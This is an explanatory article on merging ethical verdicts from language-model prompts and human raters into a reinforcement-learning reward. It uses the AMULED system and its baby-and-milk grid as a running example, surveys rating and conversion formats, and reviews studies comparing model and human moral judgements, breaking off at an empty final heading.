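# Combining ethical judgements from language models and human evaluators into a reward for reinforcement learning

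## How an agent learns from ethical feedback, and why the feedback has several sources

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries out actions and gradually learns to choose those that earn a numerical reward. Somebody has to decide what earns the reward, which is harder for ethical conduct than for a game with a score. Some researchers therefore ask judges which of the agent's possible actions is ethically best and convert the answers into reward. Each judge, or source, may be a human rater, a language model, or a language model instructed to reason from one moral theory. Sources often disagree, so an aggregation rule combines their verdicts into a single verdict or score.

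The AMULED system (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2026) uses five versions of one language model to judge an agent's possible actions. Each version reasons from a different family of moral theories, and a formula merges their judgements into the reward used to train the agent.

### The Finding Milk environment

One of the two test environments for AMULED is a grid of 8 by 8 cells. A robot starts in one corner, at (0, 0), and has to fetch milk from the opposite corner, at (7, 7). Eleven babies lie in the cells between, of whom five are crying and six are asleep. The robot calms a crying baby or wakes a sleeping one by entering its cell. The grid is a smaller version of the one in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2017), which has 10 by 10 cells and 16 babies.

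In this grid, the *state* is the information the agent has before it moves, which consists of eight numbers giving the positions of the robot, the milk, the nearest crying baby and the nearest sleeping baby. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right. The *policy* assigns a probability to each action in each state, and training changes those probabilities. The *reward* is the number that follows each action; in Wu and Lin's version, the robot receives 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for any other step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole trip. Most designers discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1 (0.99 in AMULED).

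Under Wu and Lin's reward, without discounting, the shortest trip on the smaller grid takes 14 steps and returns 20 − 13 = 7. A trip of 16 steps returns 5. The grid has 3,432 shortest routes, all of which return 7, whether the robot wakes several babies or none. An agent that learns from this reward therefore has no incentive to choose a shortest route that wakes fewer babies. Dubey and colleagues found that an agent trained only for speed walked over an average of 3.8 of the six sleeping babies per trip.

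### From a hand-written reward to a learned one

The obvious remedy is to pay the agent for treating the babies well. *Reward shaping* adds a second term to the reward of the task:

reward = task reward + c × shaping reward

The coefficient c sets the weight of the second term. Dubey and colleagues tried a shaping reward of +1 for each crying baby and −1 for each sleeping one. With c = 1, such an agent will choose the best of the 3,432 shortest routes, since they all take the same number of steps. It will not take two extra steps to avoid a single sleeping baby, because it would lose 2 points of reward for the steps and save only 1 by avoiding the baby. The detour increases its total reward only if c is above 2. A designer who picks c is therefore deciding, perhaps without noticing, how much of the robot's time a baby's sleep is worth.

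AMULED updates the policy with *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO). The agent makes many trips, while a second neural network estimates the expected return from each state. PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the estimate and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. It also limits each update so that one lucky batch of trips cannot overturn the policy. Once an action's probability has moved by about a fifth in the favoured direction, moving it further brings no gain.

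Ethical training usually starts from an agent that can already do its task. Its behaviour at that point is the *base policy*, and training on new rewards could erase the old skill. A *KL penalty* guards against this by lowering the reward when the new policy differs from the base policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, multiplied by a weight the designer chooses. Suppose the base policy moves up or right with probability 0.5 each. A new policy with the same probabilities has zero divergence and receives no penalty, while one that moves up nine times in ten has a divergence of about 0.37.

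Shaping still leaves somebody to write down the ethical rewards. A *reward model* learns them from examples instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent's behaviour and asked which they preferred. A neural network then learned to assign a score R to each clip such that the scores predicted the choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

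P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that they will choose A 73% of the time, and if A scores 3 points higher, 95%. Because the network can score behaviour that no human has seen, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The same formula applies to ethical questions. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), on autonomous vehicles, annotators mark which of two driving sequences is more ethically appropriate, and the model learns its scores from those judgements.

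The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes its usual three steps for language models: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) uses the same procedure with an AI model in place of the human raters. AMULED is a form of RLAIF, but it does not train a reward model. Each source gives a *belief vector*, which contains the probability it assigns to each available action being the ethically best one. AMULED merges these vectors and computes the shaping reward directly from the result.

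### How language models came to be the judges

Early designers of ethical agents wrote the ethical rewards by hand. Wu and Lin objected that nobody can list every situation in which ethics matters, and that the right verdict may change with the circumstances. Their alternative, ethics shaping, drew the reward from records of ordinary human behaviour, assuming that most people behave ethically most of the time. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) used a trained model of morality to steer agents in games, and found that the model's errors added noise to the learning and lowered the agents' scores. A review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), listed 22 works that built ethics into the reward function and eight that built it into the policy. Language models then made it possible to ask for a reasoned verdict on a situation described in words,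 as AMULED does.

Later systems inherited the test environments of ethics shaping and part of its logic. Wu and Lin turned the behavioural records into a "human policy", the probability that a person would take each action in each state. The agent received a penalty for taking an action that its own policy favoured but people almost never take, and a bonus for taking one that its policy neglected but people strongly favour. Both amounts grew with the divergence between the two policies, and the reward was otherwise unchanged. In the milk grid, the human data came from simulated walkers that obeyed two rules, to comfort crying babies and avoid quiet ones, with a probability of 0.95. The agent comforted more crying babies than the walkers did, because it could plan a route while they only reacted to babies in neighbouring cells. The experiment shows that the method can recover rules from behaviour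 that contains them, but not whether real human records contain them so cleanly.

Wu and Lin also considered only norms that nearly everyone follows, such as helping the injured. A single pooled source of feedback is enough for such norms, but several sources are needed when people disagree about the norms.

### Five families of moral theory

Philosophers have not settled which moral theory is correct, and neither has society at large, as Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out. AMULED responds by covering five families, which its designers call *moral clusters*. The instructions to the language model, printed in the preprint by Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, characterise them roughly as follows:

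- Consequentialist ethics judges an action by its outcomes and aims at the greatest overall good.
- Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it keeps to moral rules and duties that hold for everyone.
- Virtue ethics asks what a person of good character would do.
- Care ethics puts relationships, and the needs of the particular people involved, first.
- Social justice ethics looks to fairness, equality and the terms on which people live together.

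The families are broad, and some contain theories that conflict. The instructions place classical utilitarianism, which counts everyone's pleasure and pain, under the consequentialist heading with ethical egoism, which counts only one's own interest. Kant's ethics shares the deontological heading with divine command theory. A verdict from "the consequentialist source" is therefore already the language model's own blend of theories. The five families also cover more than was usual. The classification by Vishwanath and colleagues has headings for consequentialist, deontological and virtue ethics and for the values of human experts, but none for care or social justice.

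### Why sources disagree

In one possible state, the robot has a sleeping baby in the cell to its right and an empty cell above. Either move brings it one step closer to the milk. Four sources assign a probability of 0.1 to moving right, and a fifth assigns 0.9. How the designer should treat the fifth source depends on why it differs.

A source of feedback may have made a mistake. Dubey and colleagues report such mistakes in GPT-4o-mini, the model behind their five sources. The model would identify the sleeping baby on the right, state that waking it went against its moral aims, and still choose to move right because that led towards the milk, although moving up did too. Human raters also make mistakes, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. It is sensible to discount a mistake, ask again or find a better judge. Adding sources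 also helps, provided that they do not make the same mistakes. Five prompts to one language model may all share its weakness with coordinates, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

The sources may also disagree because they apply different moral theories. Suppose the move to the right wakes one baby but opens the only short route past three crying ones. A consequentialist judge may find the trade worthwhile, while a deontologist may hold that the robot must not disturb one child for the benefit of others. Both have read the grid correctly. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), following the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-authors, defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty about evaluative questions, which facts about the situation do not resolve. Discounting the source that disagrees would now mean discounting a theory merely because other theories outnumber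 it. That majority is arbitrary, since a designer could reverse it by writing a few more consequentialist prompts. It is better to weight each theory by its *credence*, the degree of belief that it is the right one.

Finally, people may hold different values. Two raters who apply no ethical theory may still disagree about how much a quiet night matters compared with prompt comfort. Dubey and colleagues suggest that care may count for more in collectivist societies and rules for more in legalistic settings, and that models trained mostly on Western text may tend to interpret justice in individualist terms. They offer these as examples and did not measure them. Collecting more data will give a more precise estimate of such disagreements but won't resolve them, so the designer has to decide whose values the agent should serve and how much weight to give each group. It may be better to train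 separate agents for separate communities than to train one agent on an average that suits none of them.

Differences of theory are easy to confuse with differences of value. Ecoffet and Lehman allow credences to come either from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. A survey might yield 0.6 and 0.4, but these are the shares of the population that accept each theory. Treating them as the probabilities that the theories are true requires a further argument.

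The designer cannot tell from the belief vector alone which case applies, because a value of 0.9 looks the same in all of them. The written reasoning behind the verdict gives some indication, as does asking the same question again in different words. AMULED does not sort disagreements into these cases. Its merging formula comes from sensor fusion, the engineering practice of combining readings from several instruments, where a reading that differs from the rest is often a fault. That assumption fits mistaken judgements much better than judgements that reflect a minority theory or the views of a minority of people.

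### Where designers can combine the sources

A designer can merge the verdicts at the start, in the labels used to train the agent or its reward model. AMULED does this by combining five belief vectors into one. With human raters, the simplest method is to pool their choices. If seven out of ten raters prefer sequence A to sequence B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score gap of about 0.85. Ten raters who lean mildly towards A, and would each pick it seven times in ten, produce the same gap. Pooled labels are simple to produce and work with any standard training method, but they don't distinguish a divided population from a hesitant one.

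Merging the sources at the reward stage keeps them separate until then. Each theory has its own reward function, and the agent trains on the sum of these rewards, weighted by the credence given to each theory. The designer can inspect what each theory contributes and change the credences without collecting new judgements, though the agent then needs retraining. The sum makes sense only if the theories' scores share a unit, and Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology do.

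The last place to combine judgements is the choice among policies, or among the actions that different policies favour. Ecoffet and Lehman's voting methods keep a separate estimate for each ethical theory of how well things will go after each action. At every step, the theories vote with influence in proportion to their credence. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* used a single moral judge and compared steering the agent's choice of action with changing its reward. With perfect moral labels, steering prevented many more immoral actions than subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each one. The paper also notes that a reward can take account of what an action led to, which is an advantage because some actions can be recognised as immoral only by their consequences.

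## How ethical judgements are obtained from language models and from people

The way judges are asked for their verdicts limits the information a designer has to combine. For instance, a yes-or-no label doesn't show how sure the judge was, and no later formula can recover that.

### AMULED's query

AMULED's program first turns the eight numbers of the robot's state into a paragraph of English. The template, printed in Dubey and colleagues' appendix, starts by describing the task and what happens when the robot enters a baby's cell. It then gives the positions recorded in the state, the number of babies still crying, and the four possible moves, with how each changes the coordinates. It also advises the model to compare distances and focus on the immediate effect of each move.

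The person who writes such a template makes some of the ethical judgements in advance. Dubey and colleagues decided that waking and calming babies were the effects worth mentioning. The text gives the location of only one sleeping baby, so a model that steers the robot around that baby may steer it into another. The advice to focus on immediate effects also fits consequentialism badly, because a consequentialist would care about the babies further along the route.

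AMULED's second test environment is a simulated five-lane road, on which a car must avoid collisions and can rescue elderly women stuck in the traffic. The program's text includes the distance to the nearest car and the nearest woman in each lane, and whether choosing that lane will cause a collision or allow a rescue. In the milk grid, the model itself has to work out from coordinates whether a move lands on a baby, and GPT-4o-mini made its mistakes in this kind of reasoning.

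A system prompt precedes the state description and stays the same for every query. It describes the five moral clusters through 21 theories, five of them consequentialist and four in each of the other clusters. For each theory, it lists key concepts and the factors a decision must take into account. For Kantian ethics, these factors include universality, respect for autonomy and moral duty. The prompt contains no rule for weighing the theories within a cluster against each other.

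All five sources receive this system prompt and differ only in a line at the end of the state description, which tells the model to behave as an agent with a credence of 1.0 in one cluster and 0.0 in the other four. Credences normally express degrees of belief, but here they just select one cluster. A designer could instead write 0.6 and 0.4 and leave the model to balance two clusters, but would then have no formula to inspect or adjust. For one comparison, Dubey and colleagues removed the credences and told the model to behave as a moral agent.

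The query also contains worked examples, which are sample scenarios with complete answers. They show the model the expected layout and demonstrate *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before giving its verdict. Because each example answer has to favour some action, the examples may influence the model's verdicts as well as the layout of its answers.

Dubey and colleagues set the *temperature* to 0. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or word fragment and then picking one, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable. The same query therefore produces nearly the same reply each time, which makes the results easier to reproduce. But repeating the query then reveals little about how uncertain a verdict is, so the uncertainty has to be read from the probabilities that the model writes in its reply.

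The reply starts with the model's reasoning and ends with a line that lists each action and its probability. These probabilities must sum to 1. The program reads that line as the belief vector, and the reasoning has no further effect on the reward.

The following case is an illustration with invented numbers. The robot stands at (3, 2), the nearest sleeping baby lies at (4, 2) and the nearest crying baby at (3, 4). The query gives care ethics a credence of 1.0. The model might reason that moving right would wake the sleeping baby, whereas moving up brings the robot just as close to the milk and one step closer to a child who needs comfort. Its last line might then read:

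`{"0": 0.85, "1": 0.03, "2": 0.04, "3": 0.08}`

The keys 0 to 3 stand for up, down, left and right. Four more queries, identical except for the credences, supply the other belief vectors. The five vectors form a table with five rows and four columns, and AMULED applies its aggregation rule to this table.

The meaning of a belief of 0.85 is less clear. Dubey and colleagues describe beliefs both as estimates of which action is best and as a measure of how good each action is. The model would have to output 0.5 for each of two moves if it were certain that they were equally good, but also if only one were right and it could not determine which.

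The accounts of the format also differ. In the query, each source's probabilities must sum to 1 across the actions, but in the appendix to the preprint they sum to 1 across the theories. In the journal version, Dubey and colleagues give an example of a car that can swerve, continue or brake, with merged values of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 1.6. AMULED's merging formula compares the sources as probability distributions over actions, so each source's probabilities must sum to 1 across the actions, as in the query.

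### Other ways of asking a model

An older approach is to train a model on human moral labels and use its predictions as verdicts. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, built the ETHICS dataset to test how well language models can make such predictions. It contains more than 130,000 examples in five parts, and each part has its own kind of question:

- For commonsense morality, the model decides whether the narrator of a story clearly should not have acted as described.
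- For deontology, it decides whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable. Somebody who is asked to walk a dog can reasonably answer that the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago, but not that the neighbours don't walk theirs.
- For justice, it decides whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable.
- For virtue ethics, it decides whether a character trait fits the behaviour described.
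- For utilitarianism, it gives each scenario a number, so that more pleasant scenarios receive higher numbers.

These questions suit their theories better than AMULED's single question to all five clusters. But the answers are harder to merge, because a verdict on an excuse and a pleasantness score measure different things. A designer could use each part to train a separate reward model for its theory.

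The labels record no disagreement. Several online workers other than the writer relabelled each scenario, and the researchers discarded those on which the workers disagreed. The researchers also took longer stories from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the narrator was in the wrong, and kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. A classifier trained on these labels still outputs a probability, which measures its confidence about what the consensus would be. It learned to estimate this only from cases in which a consensus existed.

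Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether such probabilities could reveal contested cases. They collected about 1,000 stories on which the voters had split roughly evenly, and measured how often a model was less certain about a contested story than about a clear one. Three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%, where guessing would score 50%. These models date from 2018 and 2019, and later ones may do better, but any model can learn little about disputes from labels that leave them out. Irrelevant details also changed the probabilities. In a sentence about advising a woman to be sterilised, changing her name from Lauren to Ruth lowered the probability of wrongdoing from 55% to 46%.

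*Constitutional AI* (2022) trained a chat assistant to be helpful and harmless. To judge harmlessness, a feedback model read a conversation, two possible replies marked A and B, and a written principle for choosing the more harmless one. The researchers used the probability the model assigned to each letter as its answer, rather than asking it to state a confidence. If A has a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2, with the remainder on other words, dividing each by their total of 0.8 gives 0.75 and 0.25. These normalized probabilities became the training targets for a reward model. Human raters still supplied the helpfulness labels.

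This format records uncertainty without relying on the model to describe its own confidence. *Constitutional AI* relied on the expectation that the probabilities would be fairly well calibrated, so that answers given a 75% probability would be right about three times in four. However, a choice between two replies does not show whether either is acceptable, and the result depends on the principle used, whether developers or members of the public wrote it. For the milk grid, a designer could label the four moves A to D and read off their probabilities as a belief vector.

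The simplest way to get a judgement is to ask for a number. Hendrycks and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to rate the pleasantness of activities from 1 to 10, after showing it examples such as 7 for a walk in the park and 2 for falling down the stairs at school. They called the example ratings somewhat arbitrary, but GPT-3's scores still ordered 74% of the test pairs correctly. Scores can show that all four of a robot's moves are bad, which a belief vector can't do because its entries always sum to 1. But a single score doesn't measure uncertainty, so a 5 may mean that the action is mediocre or that the judge doesn't know.

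### Asking people

People can answer in most of these formats too. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) collected *ratings* for *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They adapted 50 short descriptions of actions from the ETHICS dataset and asked people to rate each from 0 to 100 on ten values, including honesty and fairness. The average of 20 people's ratings determined the reward an agent received for choosing each action.

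An average is convenient as a reward but hides how much the raters disagreed. If ten people rate an action at 90 and ten rate it at 10, the average is 50, the same as if all twenty had rated it 50. In the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, the reward for every action varied randomly around the average by about one point, regardless of how much the raters had disagreed about it. Averaging also assumes that one person's 70 means the same as another's.

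*Pairwise comparisons* avoid the second problem, because the rater only has to say which of two options is better. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them for the utilitarian part of ETHICS partly because people would struggle to separate scenarios of similar quality on a coarse numerical scale. The other reason was that utilities have no natural zero or unit, so adding 10 to all of them, or doubling them all, leaves every preference unchanged. However, a ranking of four actions doesn't show whether they are all harmful or all kind. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from six pairs for four actions to 45 pairs for ten. A rater who sees no difference between two options still has to choose one unless the form allows a tie.

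With *live feedback*, a person watches the agent during training and rewards or penalises what it does. The person judges real behaviour, including in situations that nobody thought to describe beforehand. But they judge only the action the agent took, whereas a belief vector also covers the alternatives. The feedback also comes after any harm, so the baby is already awake when the robot receives its penalty. Wynn and colleagues give the example of a robot assistant that steals sweets. They want the penalty to teach it to avoid similar harmful acts before it tries them.

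The greater obstacle is the number of judgements needed. Wynn and colleagues doubt that users would be willing or able to respond hundreds or thousands of times. Each of their agents trained for 1,000 steps, so they collected the ratings once and used a program to supply them as feedback. The base training in AMULED takes 500,000 steps. It needs no ethical feedback, but one person judging every step at ten seconds each would need almost 1,400 hours. At the same rate, judging a single 300-step drive in the road environment would take 50 minutes. People can usually assess only a sample, so a reward model or a language model has to judge the rest. Dubey and colleagues expect human judgements to be the closest to human values, but perhaps too sparse for environments with many states and actions.

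*Written reasons* help the designer to tell a misreading of the scene from a difference in values, but the training algorithm needs numbers, so someone has to turn the text into labels. ETHICS labels the reasons themselves. In part of the justice section, workers described how one person usually treats another, then wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable explanations for a change in that treatment. The labels show which considerations people accept, which a vote on actions would leave out, but not how much weight each consideration deserves when several apply at once.

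### What raters see and whose ethics they record

A rater needs the facts that make an action right or wrong. In the milk grid, these include whether the baby in the next cell is asleep, where the other moves would have led, and what the robot could have known. In ETHICS, the text is assumed to contain every essential fact, so breaking into a building counts as wrong, even though a firefighter might have good reason to do it. Wynn and colleagues shortened the ETHICS scenarios. For example, they reduced a claim about who deserves to pick up illegal items at the post office to an instruction to pick them up. An agent can carry out that instruction, but the rater can no longer tell who is acting or why.

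Human and model judges should also see the same facts. A person looking at a map of the whole grid sees all eleven babies, while AMULED's language model is given the positions of only two. The person might send the robot right to reach three crying babies whose positions the model was not given. They would then disagree because they had different information rather than different ethical views, and no aggregation rule could detect this from the numbers.

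The instructions determine whose ethical views the answers reflect. A rater may give three different answers to "Which move is best?", "Which move would most people consider best?" and "Which move would a deontologist choose?" For the utilitarian part of ETHICS, workers ranked scenarios from the viewpoint of a typical person from the United States. This probably reduces disagreement, but the rankings then reflect workers' beliefs about other people's preferences as well as the workers' own preferences.

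The choice of raters matters for the same reason. The workers for ETHICS were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When annotators from India relabelled the commonsense test set, their majority verdicts matched 93.9% of the labels, and Hendrycks and colleagues attribute many of the remaining differences to idioms and misunderstandings. This figure is weak evidence about agreement on contested questions, because the researchers had already removed most of them. Wynn and colleagues recruited English-speaking internet users in the United States, and warn against using their ratings to certify a model as moral.

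The "human" feedback in AMULED came from a program, not from people. Dubey and colleagues wrote the program to give higher probabilities to moves that serve the ethical sub-goals, and used the probability of the agent's chosen move as the shaping reward. They describe its rules as a proxy for ground truth and leave the comparison with real observers to later research. When AMULED outperforms "human" feedback, it therefore outperforms a reward computed from rules its own designers wrote.

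### Putting the answers into one format

Dubey and colleagues point out that human raters could replace the moral clusters in AMULED's table of beliefs. The raters' answers would first have to be converted into belief vectors. The table below uses invented answers to show how different conversions work when a sleeping baby lies to the robot's right. Some rows do not sum exactly to 1 because of rounding.

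| Answer or conversion | Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes of ten raters for the best move | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the votes | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Share after adding one vote to each move | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Average rating from 0 to 100 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Rating divided by the sum of ratings | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Exponential conversion, d = 20 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
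| Exponential conversion, d = 10 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Classifier's probability that the move is acceptable | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| That probability divided by the sum | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

Vote shares are the easiest to calculate. If 70% of raters choose moving up, treating 0.70 as the probability that moving up is ethically best assumes that the raters are all trying to answer one question with one right answer, and that a more popular answer is more likely to be right. If the raters hold different ethical values, 0.70 measures only how popular the move is. Vote shares also count a rater with a slight preference the same as one who is certain.

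The vector also doesn't record the number of raters. Seven votes out of ten and 700 out of 1,000 produce the same vector, although the standard error of the share, a measure of its sampling uncertainty, is 0.14 for ten raters and 0.014 for 1,000. A share of zero for moving down is especially doubtful with only ten raters, because an eleventh might have voted for it. A common remedy is to add one vote to each move before calculating the shares, which keeps every probability above zero and has less effect as the number of raters grows.

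Ratings require a more arbitrary choice. Dividing each by the sum assumes that zero on the scale means no merit at all. If the same raters had used a scale from 100 to 200, their ratings would be 180, 140, 140 and 120, and the belief in moving up would fall from 0.44 to 0.31. The exponential conversion avoids this dependence on the zero point:

belief in action i = e^(rᵢ/d) / (sum of e^(rⱼ/d) over all actions j)

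Here r is the rating, and d controls how strongly a difference in ratings affects the beliefs. The ratings don't determine d, but lowering it from 20 to 10 raises the belief in the action "move up" from 0.76 to 0.96. Choosing d is easier for comparisons, because Bradley–Terry scores can go into the same equation with d set to 1. This assumes that the odds between two actions stay the same when others become available.

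A classifier that separates acceptable from unacceptable actions causes a different problem. In the table, it is fairly confident that three moves are acceptable and one is not. After division, no move has a belief above 0.35, so the classifier appears undecided. Its scores measure whether each move is permissible, but the belief vector should represent which move is best, so querying the classifier more often would not help.

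A designer can also convert in the other direction, by asking the language model the same question ten times at a higher temperature, or in ten different wordings, and counting its answers as votes. These votes have the same format as the human raters' votes, but they measure how much one model's answers vary rather than how much people disagree.

Finally, the designer must decide how many rows the raters receive. If the designer combines the ten raters into one belief vector alongside AMULED's five and weights every row equally in an average, the raters contribute one sixth of the result. If the designer gives each rater a separate row, they contribute two thirds. Separate rows also preserve the raters' disagreements, provided that each rater gives probabilities. A rater who only votes for moving up would be entered as (1, 0, 0, 0), which may overstate his or her certainty.

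## Quality, consistency and cost of model and human judgements

Putting the answers into one format makes them comparable but does not show how far a designer should trust each source. Quality is hard to measure because researchers can score a moral verdict only against a reference, which is itself somebody's judgement. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. Fifty-two compared the models' verdicts with a reference such as crowd labels or expert opinion. Only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, that is, within acceptable moral bounds even if it differed from the reference. Snoswell and colleagues argue that many moral questions have no single correct answer, because reasonable people disagree about them. A high score on such questions shows that a source agrees with the people behind the reference, but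 does not establish that it is right.

Almost all the papers also used scenarios that highlighted the morally relevant facts, as AMULED's template does. Their scores are therefore little evidence of whether a model would notice those facts unaided.

### Agreement with a human majority

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected new labels for 500 short scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, 100 from each of its five parts. Three people judged each scenario, and their majority verdict served as the reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched it on 88.3% to 88.9% of the scenarios. The human annotators agreed with each other on 88.1%.

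These figures measure different things, although they look equal. The models were compared with the majority judgement of three annotators, which is steadier than any one person's. If two annotators agree 88.1% of the time, all three must have agreed on about 82% of the scenarios, and the average annotator must have matched the majority on about 94%. The 94% figure favours the annotators, because each of them helped to form the majority. A fair test would compare a person and a model separately with the same panel, which would include neither of them.

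The three models agreed with one another on 91.2% of the scenarios, more often than the human annotators did. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.815 for the models and 0.755 for the annotators. High agreement among models has a drawback when their judgements are pooled, because they may share the same mistakes.

Average scores also hide large differences between kinds of question. The three models scored 91% to 94% on commonsense morality but 82% to 88% on justice. Gemma 12B, a smaller open model, matched the majority on 91% of the commonsense items but on only 50.5% of the utilitarian ones, where random guessing would give about 50%. A model can judge well under one moral theory and little better than chance under another, so a designer who uses one model for five theories, as AMULED does, should check each theory separately.

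Machidon and colleagues then compared the reasons people and models gave for their judgements. When people and models judged an action in the commonsense part to be wrong, they chose one or more of ten principles, such as harm, honesty or respect, to explain why. The researchers measured the overlap between two judges as the number of principles both chose, divided by the number that either chose. For example, if one judge chose harm and honesty and another chose harm and respect, their overlap would be one third. The average overlap was 0.42 between two people, 0.69 between two of the leading models, and 0.35 between a person and a model.

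AMULED discards the reasoning, so an odd reason does no harm as long as the verdict is acceptable. It may matter in a new situation, where two judges with different reasons can reach different verdicts. But a model's stated reasons are uncertain evidence of how it would judge a new situation, since its explanation may not reflect what produced its verdict, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge.

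### Dilemmas that divide people

ETHICS contains few real disputes because its makers removed most scenarios on which people disagreed. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) keeps such disagreement in its dataset of 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma. The dilemmas come from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved wrongly, and the judgements come from its readers. Models tend to side with the narrator of such posts and may have memorised some of the discussions, so the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the posts in neutral language and discarded any rewrites that still resembled forum posts.

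For each dilemma, the researchers asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given, at temperature 1. They then measured the gap between the share of "acceptable" verdicts from people and the share from the model. If 55% of people accept an action and the model accepts it every time, the gap is 0.45, even though the model agrees with the majority.

The average gap was 0.25 for the best single models, OpenAI's GPT models, 0.28 for the Claude models, and 0.22 for a council that combined verdicts from several models. Every method did well where people largely agreed. Where people were almost evenly divided, the gap rose to about 0.3 for the council and 0.34 for the GPT models. If people are split exactly in half, a gap of 0.34 means a model gives one of the two verdicts 84% of the time. Asking one model repeatedly and counting its answers as votes would therefore greatly overstate agreement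 on a contested question.

The models also cited a narrower range of values. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in all the explanations into 60 categories. The models' ten most frequent values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most frequent. Nine values appeared on both lists. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

Part of the gap seems to come from how researchers prompt the models. When Russo and colleagues gave the models sets of values that people often cite for the topic, the average gap fell from 22 to 8 percentage points. On 300 dilemmas not used to develop the method, it fell from 24 to 11 points, and this result is the better guide to what a designer could expect. The models could evidently produce the minority verdicts, but seldom did so with an ordinary prompt. AMULED's instruction to reason from one moral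 cluster might have a similar effect, but its five clusters do not reflect how often people hold each view.

The reference here is the opinions of people who chose to comment on an English-language forum. Russo and colleagues warn that these opinions probably reflect Western, Anglo-American norms. A model with a gap of zero would reproduce that community's divisions, including any prejudices.

### Estimating the reference from the disagreement

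In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) estimated how reliable each annotator was and how likely each label was to be correct, instead of taking a majority vote, which treats every annotator as equally skilled. They used more than 250,000 annotations from nearly 700 people, who marked whether tweets, Reddit comments and news passages expressed care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. These five themes come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of morality. Recognising moral language is easier to define than judging an action, and an annotator can see that a post appeals to loyalty without agreeing with it.

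The estimation assumes that each text has an unobserved true label and that each annotator has fixed rates of missing a theme and of seeing one that is absent. Suppose three annotators each notice care in half of the texts that express it and wrongly report it in a tenth of those that don't, and only one of them marks a particular text. The probability of this pattern is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 if the text expresses care, and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if it does not. If half of all texts express care, the probability that this one does is 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.081), or 61%, although a majority vote would label it as not expressing care. If only a fifth of all texts express care, the probability falls to 28%. The procedure estimates the annotators' error rates and the frequency of each theme together from the annotations.

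Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked among the best quarter of annotators when measured against these estimated labels. On average, they missed 19.4% of the themes present, while people missed 52.7%. But they reported absent themes more often, in 16.1% of cases compared with 10.1% for people.

Agreement between the human annotators depended on whether they were trained coders or crowd workers. Skorski and Landowska report a chance-corrected score, which converts directly to the raw percentages given here. Trained coders agreed with each other on 82% to 92% of the Reddit comments, depending on the theme, and on 76% to 86% of the tweets. Crowd workers who labelled the news passages agreed on only 67% to 72%. The size of a model's reported advantage over "humans" therefore depends partly on which humans the study used.

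This method handles mistakes better than a majority vote but, like AMULED's merging formula, it treats disagreement as error. That is plausible when judging whether a post mentions loyalty, but less so when judging whether an act is right. In *The Limits of Preferences*, a talk on human feedback, Pyatkin (2025) argues that annotators often disagree because they hold different views, and that error is not the main cause.

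The choice of reference can even reverse the result. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models missed 58% to 90% of the texts that expressed loyalty or sanctity. BERT, a smaller model trained on human labels, did better. Skorski and Landowska suggest that such differences arise partly because some studies count a theme as present if a single annotator marks it, which adds many faint cases for a model to miss. The studies also tested different models, so the reference may not explain the whole difference.

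### The same question twice

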